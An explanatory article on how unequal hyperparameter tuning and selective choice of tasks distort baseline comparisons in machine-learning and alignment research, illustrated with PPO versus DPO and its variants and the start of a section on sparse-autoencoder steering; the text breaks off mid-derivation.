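# Unfair baseline comparisons in alignment research: unequal tuning and choice of tasks

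## How tuning and task choice can decide a comparison

A baseline comparison is unfair when one method beats another for reasons that have little to do with the merits of either. This matters in AI alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, because researchers usually argue for a new alignment method by comparing it with a baseline, which is an existing or very simple technique for the same job. Other researchers take up the new method if it scores higher and tend to drop it if it scores lower. How much effort went into getting each method to work and which tasks the experimenters chose can each decide the result, and readers rarely see either in full.

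Effort here mostly means tuning. A machine-learning model learns millions or billions of numbers from data, but the experimenter has to choose others, called hyperparameters, before the run starts. Examples are the learning rate, which sets how much the model changes at each step of training, and steering strength, which sets how strongly a researcher alters a model's internal activations to change its output. Good values are hard to work out in advance, so researchers try several and keep the best. The tuning budget is the amount of searching they do, measured in settings tried, compute or hours of their own time.

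To keep that search from biasing the reported score, textbooks recommend dividing the data into three parts. The model learns from the training data, and the experimenter compares settings on the validation data. The experimenter uses the test data only at the end, to estimate how well the chosen setting does on examples that influenced neither the training nor the choice. Examples kept apart like this are called held-out data. The term "held-out task" is stricter and means a whole task or dataset that nobody used while developing or tuning the method. Researchers often don't follow the textbook procedure. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) lists several well-known image and language projects whose developers picked settings on the same examples they used for the reported score, often because the benchmark's owners withhold the official test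 labels.

Alignment researchers rely on simple baselines to judge quickly whether a method is worth pursuing. Nobody has a direct measure of whether a model is aligned, and an elaborate technique can take months to build. It therefore makes sense to check early whether the technique beats a baseline that takes an afternoon to set up. This could be a better prompt, a few solved examples placed before the question (few-shot prompting), or a probe, which is a small classifier trained to read a property from the model's internal activations. If the baseline does as well, the elaborate method needs some other justification, such as explaining why the model behaves as it does. This reasoning is sound, but it makes the decision depend heavily on one number, and researchers who drop a good method after a flawed comparison may not come back to it.

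### Four ways a comparison can mislead

An under-tuned baseline makes a new method look better than it is, as do tasks that happen to suit the new method. The new method looks worse than it is if it is under-tuned itself or if the tasks suit the baseline. Each of these four faults arises from a different incentive or oversight, and few require dishonesty.

Most people think of an unfair baseline as an under-tuned one. In *Use Proper Baselines!*, Reiter describes a PhD student whose algorithm slightly beat the baseline in one experiment and hugely beat it in all the others. The small gain was over a published result. The student had implemented the other baselines himself, and he had carefully tuned his own algorithm but none of them. Reiter suspects that established researchers do similar things and mostly get away with it, since conference reviewers can hardly judge how well a baseline was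 tuned. Weber, Saelens and colleagues (2018), in *Essential guidelines for computational method benchmarking*, also list as a pitfall tuning some methods extensively while leaving their competitors at default settings. The choice of baseline can greatly change the reported gain. In *AutoTuneBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that speed up the software serving language models, one piece of code ran 10.6 times faster than a naive starting file but 2.03 times faster than a fair baseline.

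Incentives are part of the cause. Researchers who propose a new method have to justify its existence, and according to *Benchmarking in cluster analysis* (2018), they have trouble publishing it if it outperforms nothing. They also know their own method best, because they have worked with it for months and learned which settings break it. *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods* (Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2021) adds that authors look for a bug when their own method gives a noticeably bad result, but accept such a result from a competitor's method.

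Buchka and colleagues also estimated the combined bias in one small field, the preprocessing of data from a chip that measures DNA methylation. In papers that introduced a method, the new method ranked above the older one in 18 of 19 comparisons, or 94.7%. When people who had developed neither method later compared the same pairs, the newer one won 64.3% of the time. That is still above half, so the new methods were on average an improvement, but a much less reliable one than the original papers had reported. The survey counted wins without measuring their size, and its results cannot separate the effect of poor tuning from that of a convenient choice of data. Boulesteix, Wilson and Hapfelmeier (2017), in *Towards evidence-based computational statistics*, call a comparison neutral when the researchers prefer none of the methods and have, as a group, about equal experience with each. Few researchers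 meet both conditions when one of the methods is very new.

The same lack of experience works against a new method when somebody else runs it. A sceptic downloads the code, keeps the default settings, gets a poor score and reports that the idea does not work. A researcher promoting a still newer method has even less reason to look for better settings. With an older method, researchers have had years to learn which settings to use. Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017), in *Are GANs Created Equal?*, warned that relying on recommended settings might be unfair because the research community had already tuned several of the popular models. Giving every method the same number of tries helps, but a method with six hyperparameters needs more tries than a method with two. Lucic and colleagues accepted that handicap as fair, because practitioners face the same search. That makes sense for choosing a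 method to use now, but ease of tuning should probably count for less when the question is whether an idea can work at all.

Task choice can be just as decisive. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018), which documents a large collection of datasets for classifying time series, demonstrates this with a deliberately bad method that discards the first quarter of every series before measuring how far apart two series are. The method beats the baseline on all twenty datasets in a hand-picked subset, but performs badly on the full archive. The paper points out that an outsider cannot tell a subset fixed in advance from one picked after seeing the results.

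Researchers probably choose favorable tasks deliberately less often than they do so unintentionally. Boulesteix, Lauer and Eugster (2013) observe in *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences* that researchers tend to optimize a new algorithm to the datasets they have at hand during development. When the paper reports results on the same datasets, the tasks suit the method because it was developed on them.

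Other tasks are unsuited to measuring what a new method adds. Ritzert (2026), in *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, collected 27,723 results from 885 papers on graph learning, where a network is supposed to learn from the connections between items as well as the items themselves. In 57.3% of the papers that reported results on a dataset called Cornell, every graph method scored below the highest score ever reached by a plain network, which ignores the connections. That comparison is somewhat harsh on the graph methods, because the highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high. Still, Cornell is a poor dataset for measuring what a graph method gains from the connections. Researchers keep using such datasets out of habit, since they need results comparable with those in earlier papers. The group of older datasets that includes Cornell appeared in 42.4% of the 2025 conference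 papers that used any of the five benchmark groups Ritzert tracked.

### Twenty tries against one

Suppose two methods are equally good, and each one's scores across settings are roughly normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 points. A researcher tries the new method at 20 settings, reports the best score, and runs the baseline once.

The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. With a standard deviation of about 2 points, the best of the new method's 20 runs is therefore about 3.7 points above that method's average, while the baseline's single run is expected to match its own average. The paper thus reports, on average, a gain of 3.7 points between two methods that perform equally well. The baseline wins only one time in 21, because each of the 21 runs is equally likely to score highest.

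What becomes of the 3.7 points on fresh data depends on where the variation came from. Write each score as $q + e$, where $q$ is how good the setting really is and $e$ is the luck of that particular run (the random seed, the questions that happened to be in the test). If both vary along a bell curve, independently of each other, the winning setting keeps on average this share of its lead when the researcher scores it again with new luck:

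$$\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2}$$

With a total standard deviation of 2 points, the lead divides as follows.

| Share of the variance that comes from real differences between settings | Average lead during tuning | Lead that persists on fresh data | Lead that vanishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.73 | 3.73 | 0 |
| 75% | 3.73 | 2.80 | 0.93 |
| 50% | 3.73 | 1.87 | 1.87 |
| 0% | 3.73 | 0 | 3.73 |

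Fresh data remove the luck, but they leave the unfairness in place. When real differences between settings account for all of the variance, the whole 3.73 points are a genuine improvement. The chosen setting will go on beating the baseline's single setting on any new examples from the same task, and a reader who checks only that the authors kept the test set clean will find nothing wrong. Yet the baseline would have gained just as much from 20 tries of its own. Give it those tries and the expected gap falls to zero, although in any one experiment the two best scores will still differ by chance, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. (Statisticians have formulas for how the best score grows with the tuning budget, and corrections for the habit of reporting the best.)

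Fregonara and colleagues trained 36,000 models to measure how much luck adds to a test score when settings are chosen by that score. In each search, they tried 30 settings and picked the best one twice, once by validation score and once by test score, then compared the test scores of the two picks. On CIFAR-10, a standard image-classification benchmark, choosing by test score added between 0.08 and 0.18 points, and both methods picked the same setting in nearly half the searches. On MRPC, a paraphrase-detection benchmark of about 4,000 sentence pairs, it added 1.0 to 1.6 points. The ranking of the eight models on each benchmark hardly changed, provided that the settings for all of them were chosen by test score.

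Those numbers are small next to 3.7, which suggests that with a reasonably large test set, unequal search is a bigger problem than luck. But the result covers only random search over 30 settings. A researcher who adjusts settings by hand after every look at the test score could overfit more, as Fregonara and colleagues say. Small tests are also noisier. A score of 80% on a 400-question test has a standard error of 2 points from the choice of questions alone, though settings scored on the same questions share part of that error.

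### Three tasks out of five

Now suppose both methods had the same tuning and every measurement is exact. Over five tasks, the new method differs from the baseline by +4, +2, 0, −2 and −4 points, which average to zero.

Suppose a new method's advantage over the baseline on five tasks is +4, +2, 0, −2 and −4. A paper with room for three tasks can report the first three, for an average of +2, while a critic can report the last three, for an average of −2. Of the ten ways to choose three tasks, four favour the new method, four favour the baseline and two give a tie. The individual results are accurate whichever tasks are chosen. Fresh examples from the paper's three tasks would only confirm the +2, because the advantage on those tasks is real. Someone has to run a task the paper left out to find that the advantage does not extend further.

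Real benchmarks leave about as much freedom to pick a winner as this toy one. Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024), in *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, ran 13 forecasting methods on 13 datasets. They found that by choosing which four datasets to report, the usual number in such papers by their account, an author could present six of the methods (46%) as the best and ten as among the top three. Testing on six datasets instead of three cut the risk of naming the wrong winner by about 40%.

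Authors choose more than the datasets. Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues (2021), in *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options*, took a finished comparison of 13 methods for predicting patient survival and recomputed the ranking under 288 combinations of dataset group, performance measure, treatment of missing values and way of averaging. Eight methods came first at least once, and four more reached second place. The remaining method, a reference that uses no information about the individual patient, ranked as high as third. The ranking was not arbitrary, since one method, which uses only clinical data, came first or second in about half of the combinations. The study shows how much an author could change a ranking through these choices, but it does not measure how often authors do so.

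### Re-tuning studies before 2025

The studies that made this problem widely known date from 2017 to 2020 and concern models that nobody would use today. They are still worth knowing because they did the tedious work of tuning the old methods as thoroughly as the new ones.

In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) retested the LSTM, a recurrent network from 1997 that newer designs had supposedly overtaken. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The recurrent highway network, one of the newer designs, had a published perplexity of 65.4 on a standard corpus. After a long automatic search over hyperparameters, an LSTM of the same size reached 58.3, while the same search improved the highway network only to 62.2. Melis and colleagues think the highway network's inventors had already tuned it more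 heavily than anyone had tuned the LSTM, something they call "nearly unavoidable" when people develop a model. They could not rule out that their own set-up favoured the LSTM. Luck is a less likely explanation, because they retrained the winning settings with new random seeds and concluded that a gap of 1.0 was already robust.

Lucic and colleagues did the same for generative adversarial networks (GANs), then the leading way to generate images. They tried 100 randomly chosen settings for each model on each of four datasets. Most models could reach similar scores with enough search, and a "bad" model with a large tuning budget could beat a "good" one with a small budget. They concluded that no variant consistently outperformed an early version from 2014. In their table of best scores, however, one successor, the Wasserstein GAN, had a better average than the 2014 version on all four datasets.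 The difference was slight on handwritten digits but almost 14 points on photographs of celebrities, where the 2014 version scored 55. Some differences between models therefore remained after equal tuning, at least with the single network architecture that the study used.

The contrast between reported and retested gains was starkest in metric learning, which trains a network to place similar images close together. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) found many papers claiming relative improvements of more than 100% over the contrastive loss, a training objective from 2006. When they ran the contrastive loss and its successors on the same network, with 50 rounds of tuning for each, accuracy rose only slightly over the years, rather than steeply as the papers had reported. On one of three datasets, the contrastive loss had the highest accuracy by a common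 measure. On the other two, the best newer objective led it by 3 to 4 points.

Some of the weak baseline numbers behind the inflated claims seem to go back to a single 2016 paper that used a value of 1 for one hyperparameter of the triplet loss, another old objective, when the best value is around 0.1. Most later authors cited the low scores instead of running the old methods themselves. A badly tuned baseline can therefore make new methods look better than they should in every paper that copies its score, even if the authors tuned their own experiments carefully.

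This kind of copying, or something with the same result, has continued since these studies. Ritzert found in the autumn of 2026 that 67.1% of the graph-learning papers he analysed contained at least one result significantly worse than another paper had already published for the same method. In 38.5% of such cases, the better score closed at least half the gap to the best known result for any method. Both figures are probably too high, because his software looked for the best of many published scores, did not correct for the number of comparisons, and may have matched some results from different evaluation protocols. The rate was lower on datasets whose maintainers keep a public leaderboard, where an author can quickly look up a strong baseline.

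## Preference training: PPO, DPO and the many variants of DPO

In alignment research, too, an older method looked weak until researchers tuned it. Developers train chatbots partly on human judgements about which of two answers is better. The established method is reinforcement learning, usually with an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). Direct preference optimization (DPO), which appeared in 2023, is a much simpler way to do this, and researchers were soon getting their best academic results with it. They then published dozens of variants, most with evidence of a gain over DPO itself. More equal tuning has since reversed or shrunk many of these results.

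### Two ways to learn from preferences

PPO and DPO both start with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a language model learns to imitate good answers. People then read two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Each comparison gives a preference pair, which consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$.

PPO-based training uses these pairs to build a reward model, a second network that gives any answer a score $r(x,y)$. The scores have to predict people's choices through the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcome of paired comparisons:

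$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Then the reinforcement learning begins. The language model writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and PPO adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely, with a limit on how much a single update can change. PPO and its relatives learn from answers that the model has only just written, as the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, so the writing and scoring continue throughout training. The aim is to maximize

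$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the SFT model. The KL divergence measures how far $\pi_\theta$ has moved from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that difference is penalized. Without this penalty, the model could get high scores by exploiting errors in the reward model.

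DPO rests on the fact that this maximization has an exact solution. The best possible model takes the reference model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward, and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one:

$$\pi^*(y|x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$. Nobody can compute the last term in practice, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer. But the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term cancels. To write down what remains, let $h_\theta(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y|x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$. This log-ratio is positive if the model in training gives an answer a higher probability than the reference model does. The DPO loss is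 then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(h_\theta(y_w)-h_\theta(y_l))\big)\Big]$$

Training on this loss raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with each probability measured against the reference model's. This method requires no separate reward model, and the language model doesn't generate answers during training.

In this loss, $\beta$ sets how far the model has to move from the reference before the loss levels off. The preferred answer's implied probability of winning reaches 90% when the difference $h_\theta(y_w)-h_\theta(y_l)$ is $2.2/\beta$, which is 22 when $\beta$ is 0.1 and 220 when $\beta$ is 0.01. Training therefore pushes the two answers apart for much longer when $\beta$ is small, and the model can end up far from the reference, while a large $\beta$ keeps it close. The best value depends on the model and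 the data, so DPO users have to search for it.

### Why PPO looked weak

In early 2024, DPO and similar methods often got the best results in academic research, although the companies behind ChatGPT and Claude used PPO. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, attributed much of this discrepancy to how academics were running PPO. They started with a plain implementation that used batches of 64 examples and added three changes in turn. The first was advantage normalization, which rescales PPO's estimates of how much better than expected each answer was. The second was a larger batch. The third was to slowly update the reference model toward the model being trained, so that the penalty for diverging from the reference does not tie the trained model to its starting point.

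| | Dialogue: reward score | APPS, introductory: solved in 5 tries | APPS, competition: solved in 5 tries | CodeContest: solved in 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 0.532 | 38.6% | 3.9% | 12.0% |
| Plain PPO | 0.706 | 18.0% | 1.1% | 7.7% |
| + advantage normalization | 0.716 | 38.1% | 4.6% | 15.4% |
| + larger batch | 0.716 | 42.3% | 7.5% | 19.6% |
| + moving reference model | 0.718 | 44.4% | 9.1% | 21.4% |

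APPS and CodeContest are collections of programming problems. On APPS, plain PPO left the model worse than it had been before reinforcement learning, and a researcher who tested only on APPS would have concluded that PPO harms programming ability. On CodeContest, plain PPO beat the SFT model when each had 10 or 100 tries at a problem, but fell behind at 1,000. In dialogue, plain PPO was close to the best, so a test on dialogue alone would have revealed little of this weakness.

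The improved PPO then beat DPO on every testbed, but the margins varied widely. On HH-RLHF, a set of about 170,000 human comparisons of assistant answers, PPO scored 0.718 and DPO 0.611 according to a reward model that wasn't used in training. GPT-4 preferred PPO's answers in 42% of direct comparisons and DPO's in 30%. Iterative DPO, which repeatedly collects fresh answers from the model and labels them, came closer, with GPT-4 preferring its answers in 28% of cases and PPO's in 36%. The gap was largest in programming. PPO solved 44.4% of the introductory APPS problems, while iterative DPO solved 34.2%, less than the SFT model. On CodeContest, where each model submitted ten programs picked from 1,000 attempts, PPO solved 22.4% of the test problems, iterative DPO 3.2% and ordinary DPO none.

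That zero is a reason for caution, because the SFT model solved 15.2% of the same problems and the DPO model was writing meaningless fragments of code after one pass through the data. The run had broken down, which may have been due to a flaw in DPO but could equally have been due to bad settings or unsuitable data. The two methods also learned from different information. PPO learned from the results of running its own newly generated programs on test cases, while ordinary DPO learned from correct and incorrect programs in the dataset.

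Xu and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for such failures. If the data contain a single pair in which answer A beat answer B, the DPO loss reaches its minimum once B has zero probability, however the probability is divided among the other answers. A model that gives A 10% of the time and an unrelated answer C 90% of the time therefore has the same loss as one that always gives A. PPO's penalty rules out the first model if the reference model never produces C. In a small artificial experiment, DPO raised the probability of one answer that was not in the data from 0.11 to 0.23.

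Their safety experiments show how much DPO, too, could gain from extra work. On SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety, DPO initially produced safe answers 55.4% of the time. Starting from a model already fine-tuned on safe answers raised this to 71.8%, filtering out pairs in which both answers had the same safety label raised it to up to 95.8%, and iterative DPO reached 99.9%. PPO reached 99.5% from the original starting model and remained clearly ahead in helpfulness. A comparison of safety alone could have shown a large win for PPO or a tie, depending on the version of DPO.

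Later in 2024, the developers of the open Tulu models compared PPO and DPO on the same data and found a much smaller lead for PPO, at most 2.5% in mathematics and 1.2% in general domains. The failures that Xu and colleagues saw in programming were therefore probably not typical of DPO.

Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, reached the opposite conclusion. They gave each of 17 methods the same compute budget and tried all 27 combinations of three values for each of three hyperparameters. DPO, a variant called IPO, and REINFORCE, a much older and simpler form of reinforcement learning, were among the best on summarization and dialogue, but PPO was not. Part of the disagreement is about naming, because the method they called DPO collected new preferences during training and so resembled the iterative version.

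The equal budget may also have been less fair than it sounds. For PPO, the search covered the learning rate, the weight of the KL penalty and one other setting, but not batch size, which had mattered so much in programming. If the fixed batch size did not suit PPO, varying the other three settings would not have revealed it. For most methods, the best learning rate was the lowest one tried, which suggests that the search should have included lower values.

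The measurements were also noisy. The judge was a model that Spangher and colleagues found to be right 70% of the time. If its errors were random, a true lead of 10 percentage points would shrink to 4. With 200 test prompts, each win rate also has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The order near the top of the ranking, which covers models of 2 billion parameters, is therefore not very secure.

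### The variants and their claims

Researchers have altered nearly every part of the DPO loss. IPO (identity preference optimization) replaces the logistic curve with a squared error, so that training moves the gap between the two log-ratios toward a fixed value instead of widening it without end. KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimization) trains on single answers that users marked as good or bad, instead of on pairs. ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization) drops the reference model and adds a preference term to supervised fine-tuning, which combines the two training stages into one. SimPO (simple preference optimization) also drops the reference model. It scores an answer by its average log-probability per token and adds a target margin, $\gamma$, between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers.

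Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024) point out in *RainbowPO* that each variant was claimed to outperform DPO, but the papers used different base models, data, set-ups and measures. They broke more than ten variants into seven components and found four of the components useful. ORPO turned out to be close to DPO with the reference model removed and each answer's log-probability divided by its length. SimPO later used the same length correction, apparently without anyone noticing the connection. *Suan* (2026) likewise gives a general formula that covers most methods of this type. Given this overlap, small differences in performance should not be too surprising.

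Some claimed improvements also failed to carry over to another group's experiments. When Zhao and colleagues tuned DPO and IPO separately, DPO did better on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which a language model compares a system's answers with those of a fixed opponent. Adding SimPO's margin to DPO made the scores steadily worse. They then combined three useful components into their own variant, RainbowPO, which raised the win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model from 22.92% to 51.66%. Like other new methods, RainbowPO was tuned by its inventors, who also used AlpacaEval 2 both to choose between components and to report the final score.

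Answer length can bias these comparisons. Zhao and colleagues cite an earlier finding that win rates from a model judge had a correlation of 0.96 with the average number of unique tokens in the answers. DPO tends to make answers longer, so on a benchmark that doesn't correct for length, it could score higher without giving better answers, and a length-normalized variant could score lower. AlpacaEval 2 therefore also reports a length-controlled win rate, which most of the later comparisons use.

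By mid-2025, some researchers regarded SimPO as the exception among DPO variants. *ConfPO* (2025) builds on it, citing SimPO's significant gains over DPO on AlpacaEval 2 and a similar benchmark, Arena-Hard, where many other variants had shown no consistent advantage.

### Eight methods in one search

*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov et al., 2025; final version at ICML 2026) is the most thorough tuning study of these losses. It compares DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO with four less common losses (APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT), but leaves out KTO.

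To compare the methods fairly, they first gave each one a separate SFT stage, which ORPO and ASFT normally combine with preference training. On Llama 3.1 8B, ORPO's length-controlled win rate rose from 14.8% in its original form to 24.1% with the separate stage, about the same as DPO's 23.4%.

They also added a $\beta$ to ORPO and ASFT, which had none. Setting it to 1 restores the original preference term. In a larger set-up with the same model, tuning $\beta$ added 3.46 points for ORPO and 8.27 for ASFT. With a 3-billion-parameter model summarizing Reddit posts, tuning added 7.0 and 43.4 points, respectively. ASFT had looked very weak on that task because it lacked this hyperparameter. However, the version of ORPO that performs about as well as DPO is no longer the one-stage method its inventors proposed.

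The search then covered at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates for most methods, with a range of $\beta$ suited to each loss. It used six set-ups: Llama 3B, Llama 8B and Mistral 7B on general instructions, Llama 3B on summaries, and Qwen 2.5 7B and 14B on mathematics. The table gives the length-controlled win rates for Llama 8B and the range of the best $\beta$ across all six set-ups.

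| Method | Type of loss | Best setting | Average of the next two settings | Best $\beta$ across six set-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | pairwise | 28.3% | 24.4% | 0.001 to 0.7 |
| IPO | pairwise | 28.2% | 26.5% | 0.001 to 0.05 |
| SimPO | pairwise | 27.7% | 26.7% | 0.5 to 20 |
| DPO | pairwise | 26.8% | 25.8% | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| NCA | pointwise | 23.2% | 22.2% | 0.0001 to 0.001 |
| Cal-DPO | pointwise | 23.2% | 22.5% | 0.00001 to 0.0005 |
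| APO-Zero | pointwise | 23.2% | 22.2% | 0.0005 to 0.01 |
| ASFT | pointwise | 20.8% | 20.0% | 0.001 to 0.5 |

The advantages of IPO, SimPO and ORPO over DPO mostly disappeared. They led it by at most 1.4 points, and each score had a standard error of about 0.8. The difference between pairwise and pointwise methods remained. A pairwise loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' scores, while a pointwise loss pushes the preferred answer's score up and the rejected one's down separately. Every pairwise method beat every pointwise method, both here and on Arena-Hard, where the pairwise methods scored 19.0% to 21.5% and the pointwise methods scored 13.5% to 17.3%.

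There are 70 ways to split eight methods into two groups of four, so if the grouping is irrelevant, the probability of a perfect separation is 1 in 70, or 0.014. That figure would be too low if somebody had chosen the grouping after seeing the scores. But the same perfect separation appeared on Mistral 7B, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

Elsewhere the gap was small or absent. On the summaries, seven of the eight methods won more than 90% of their comparisons, and on general instructions the 3-billion-parameter model scored between 10.3% and 11.4% whichever method trained it. In mathematics, the scores of the pairwise and pointwise methods overlapped at 7 billion parameters. At 14 billion, the pairwise methods averaged 31.5% to 32.8% over six tests and the pointwise ones 30.8% to 31.0%. Cal-DPO, a pointwise method, still had the highest score at that size on GSM8K, a set of school-level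 word problems, with 87.6% against DPO's 87.3%. A paper that reported only GSM8K could therefore have ranked Cal-DPO first.

Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest a mechanism for the gap between pairwise and pointwise methods. Adding the same number to the scores of both answers leaves a pairwise loss unchanged but alters a pointwise one. Pointwise training therefore also shifts the average score for each prompt, which uses some of the model's capacity without improving the ranking. The gap should appear only on tasks of intermediate difficulty, because the model has capacity to spare on easy tasks and too little for either method to do well on very hard ones. Tiny networks trained on artificial data with a bias specific to each prompt behaved this way, and the gap disappeared when the bias was removed. For large models, the explanation is still a hypothesis.

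Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that the way of scoring an answer matters less than the choice between pairwise and pointwise methods, but one of the extra scores they tried, from a DPO variant called f-DPO, is an exception. At 14 billion parameters, its pairwise version reached 28.4%, below all four pointwise methods in the table. Their hyperparameter search was also uneven. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama, three of the four pointwise methods did best at the lowest learning rate tested, so they might have improved with a still lower one, while DPO and IPO did best at the highest. SimPO was tested at only one learning rate on that model. On the smaller Qwen model, SimPO's grid had up to 264 combinations and DPO's had 24, yet SimPO scored lower, at 28.9% against 30.2%.

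### Twenty losses with fixed settings

The most direct check so far agrees with part of this result, but it repeats some of the faults that Gorbatovski and colleagues had tried to remove. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with DPO and 19 variants, five times each, and tested it on GSM8K. After a correction for the number of comparisons, no variant was significantly better than DPO, which scored 49.8%, and only SimPO was significantly worse, at 38.2%. KTO scored about the same as DPO, at 50.5%.

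The experiment could easily have missed a useful gain, because ORPO's lead of 4.1 points was not statistically significant in the corrected test. Li also used fixed settings instead of tuning each variant, arguing that most practitioners do the same and that a full search would take too much compute.

SimPO's low score is weak evidence against the method itself, because its settings look especially unsuitable. SimPO's inventors recommend a margin of about half of $\beta$, whereas Li used a $\beta$ of 0.1 and a margin of 0.5, five times $\beta$. The preferred answer then reaches the margin only when its tokens are on average about 150 times as probable as the rejected answer's, which is hardly possible for two sensible answers. Gorbatovski and colleagues got their best mathematics results for SimPO with a $\beta$ of 20.

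With the same settings, SimPO came first when Li moved to a 7-billion-parameter model, scoring 85.8% against 83.9% for DPO and 76.4% for plain SFT. Li attributes the reversal to model size. Formatting seems to explain much of SimPO's lead over SFT, because the strict scoring rule marks correct answers wrong if they are in the wrong format. Under a more lenient rule, SimPO's score falls by 4.9 points to about 80.9%, and SFT's rises by 3.9 points to about 80.3%.

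The choice of task had an even larger effect. At 1.5 billion parameters, five methods differed by up to 19.3 points on GSM8K, whose problems were used in training, but by only 0.54 points on MATH, a harder set of competition problems. An online method related to PPO beat DPO by 8.9 points on GSM8K and by 0.1 on MATH. How much the choice of algorithm appears to matter therefore depends on which test a paper reports.

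### Ease of tuning as a merit

A score found by searching 24 settings is of little use to someone with only enough compute for three training runs. A method that works at the first attempt may be better for them, and a comparison that tunes every method to its limit hides that method's main advantage. This objection is fair, and tuning takes enough compute for it to matter. Gorbatovski and colleagues used about 651 GPU-days, while Li's whole study, with newer chips, fixed settings and mostly smaller models, took about 235 GPU-hours (roughly 10 GPU-days).

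The reply is strongest when DPO is compared with PPO. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) explains that in reinforcement learning the model has to generate answers repeatedly, and the developer has to keep the KL divergence stable and tune several sensitive hyperparameters. A mistake can do a lot of harm, as when plain PPO cut the share of introductory APPS problems solved by more than half. But DPO shifts some of the work to choosing the starting model and deciding which preference pairs to remove. In the safety experiments of Xu and colleagues, DPO's result depended heavily on both, while PPO gave safe answers 99.5% or 99.6% of the time from either starting model.

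There is less evidence that any one of the variants is easier to tune. ORPO has the highest score in the table, but its next two settings average almost 4 points less, the lowest such average among the four pairwise methods. SimPO drops only 1 point and ranks first on that average, so a user with a small budget might reasonably prefer it. However, these are the best three settings from a whole search, so they are a poor guide to how a first attempt with the defaults would perform.

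Using a default $\beta$ is a problem because the best value varies so much. For DPO it was 0.003 on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.1 on the smaller Qwen model, a factor of more than 30. For ORPO the best values differ by up to a factor of 700. No single value of $\beta$ was best everywhere for any of the eight methods, although a wide range does little harm if the scores hardly change within it.

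Teams with larger budgets still choose reinforcement learning, even though it is harder. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training a language model, uses it with a reward model and freshly generated answers to improve open-ended responses. Its developers also had to select the prompts carefully. When they used a set of prompts that was more varied, the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction-following got worse.

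To support a claim that a method is easier to tune, researchers would have to report the best score a user can expect after trying one, five and twenty hyperparameter settings. A variant that beats DPO after one try and ties with it after twenty can be called easier to tune, which is a different claim from "better than DPO" and more useful to some readers. The first try also has to be fair. If researchers found a method's default settings by tuning on AlpacaEval 2 and then report the default score on AlpacaEval 2, that score already reflects a search, and a user with a different model and different prompts will have to run another.

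## Steering with sparse autoencoders: the AxBench result and the replies to it

Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a model, have had a similar argument about sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a network trained without labels to rewrite a model's internal activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. Each feature ideally corresponds to one concept, such as baseball, so switching on that feature should make the model write about baseball. Changing a model's output in this way is called steering. In a well-known demonstration from 2024, Anthropic used an SAE to make Claude keep mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge. In January 2025, however, SAEs scored far below an ordinary prompt on a benchmark called AxBench. Two replies have since reported much higher scores for SAEs. Part of the increase comes from fixing how the original test chose features, which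 was a real weakness, but part comes from changing the scoring and the concepts.

### From activations to labelled features

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it represents each token as a list of numbers called an activation vector. In the 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2, this list has 3,584 entries. A single entry seldom has a clear meaning. Many researchers think models store concepts as directions in the space of possible vectors, and that a model can store far more concepts than a vector has entries because the directions can overlap slightly.

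An SAE is an attempt to recover those directions. Its encoder turns the activation vector $x$ into a much longer list $z$ with one entry per feature, and its decoder uses $z$ to rebuild the original vector:

$$z=\sigma(xW_{\text{enc}}+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat{x}=zW_{\text{dec}}+b_{\text{dec}}$$

The function $\sigma$ sets entries below a threshold to zero. Training minimizes

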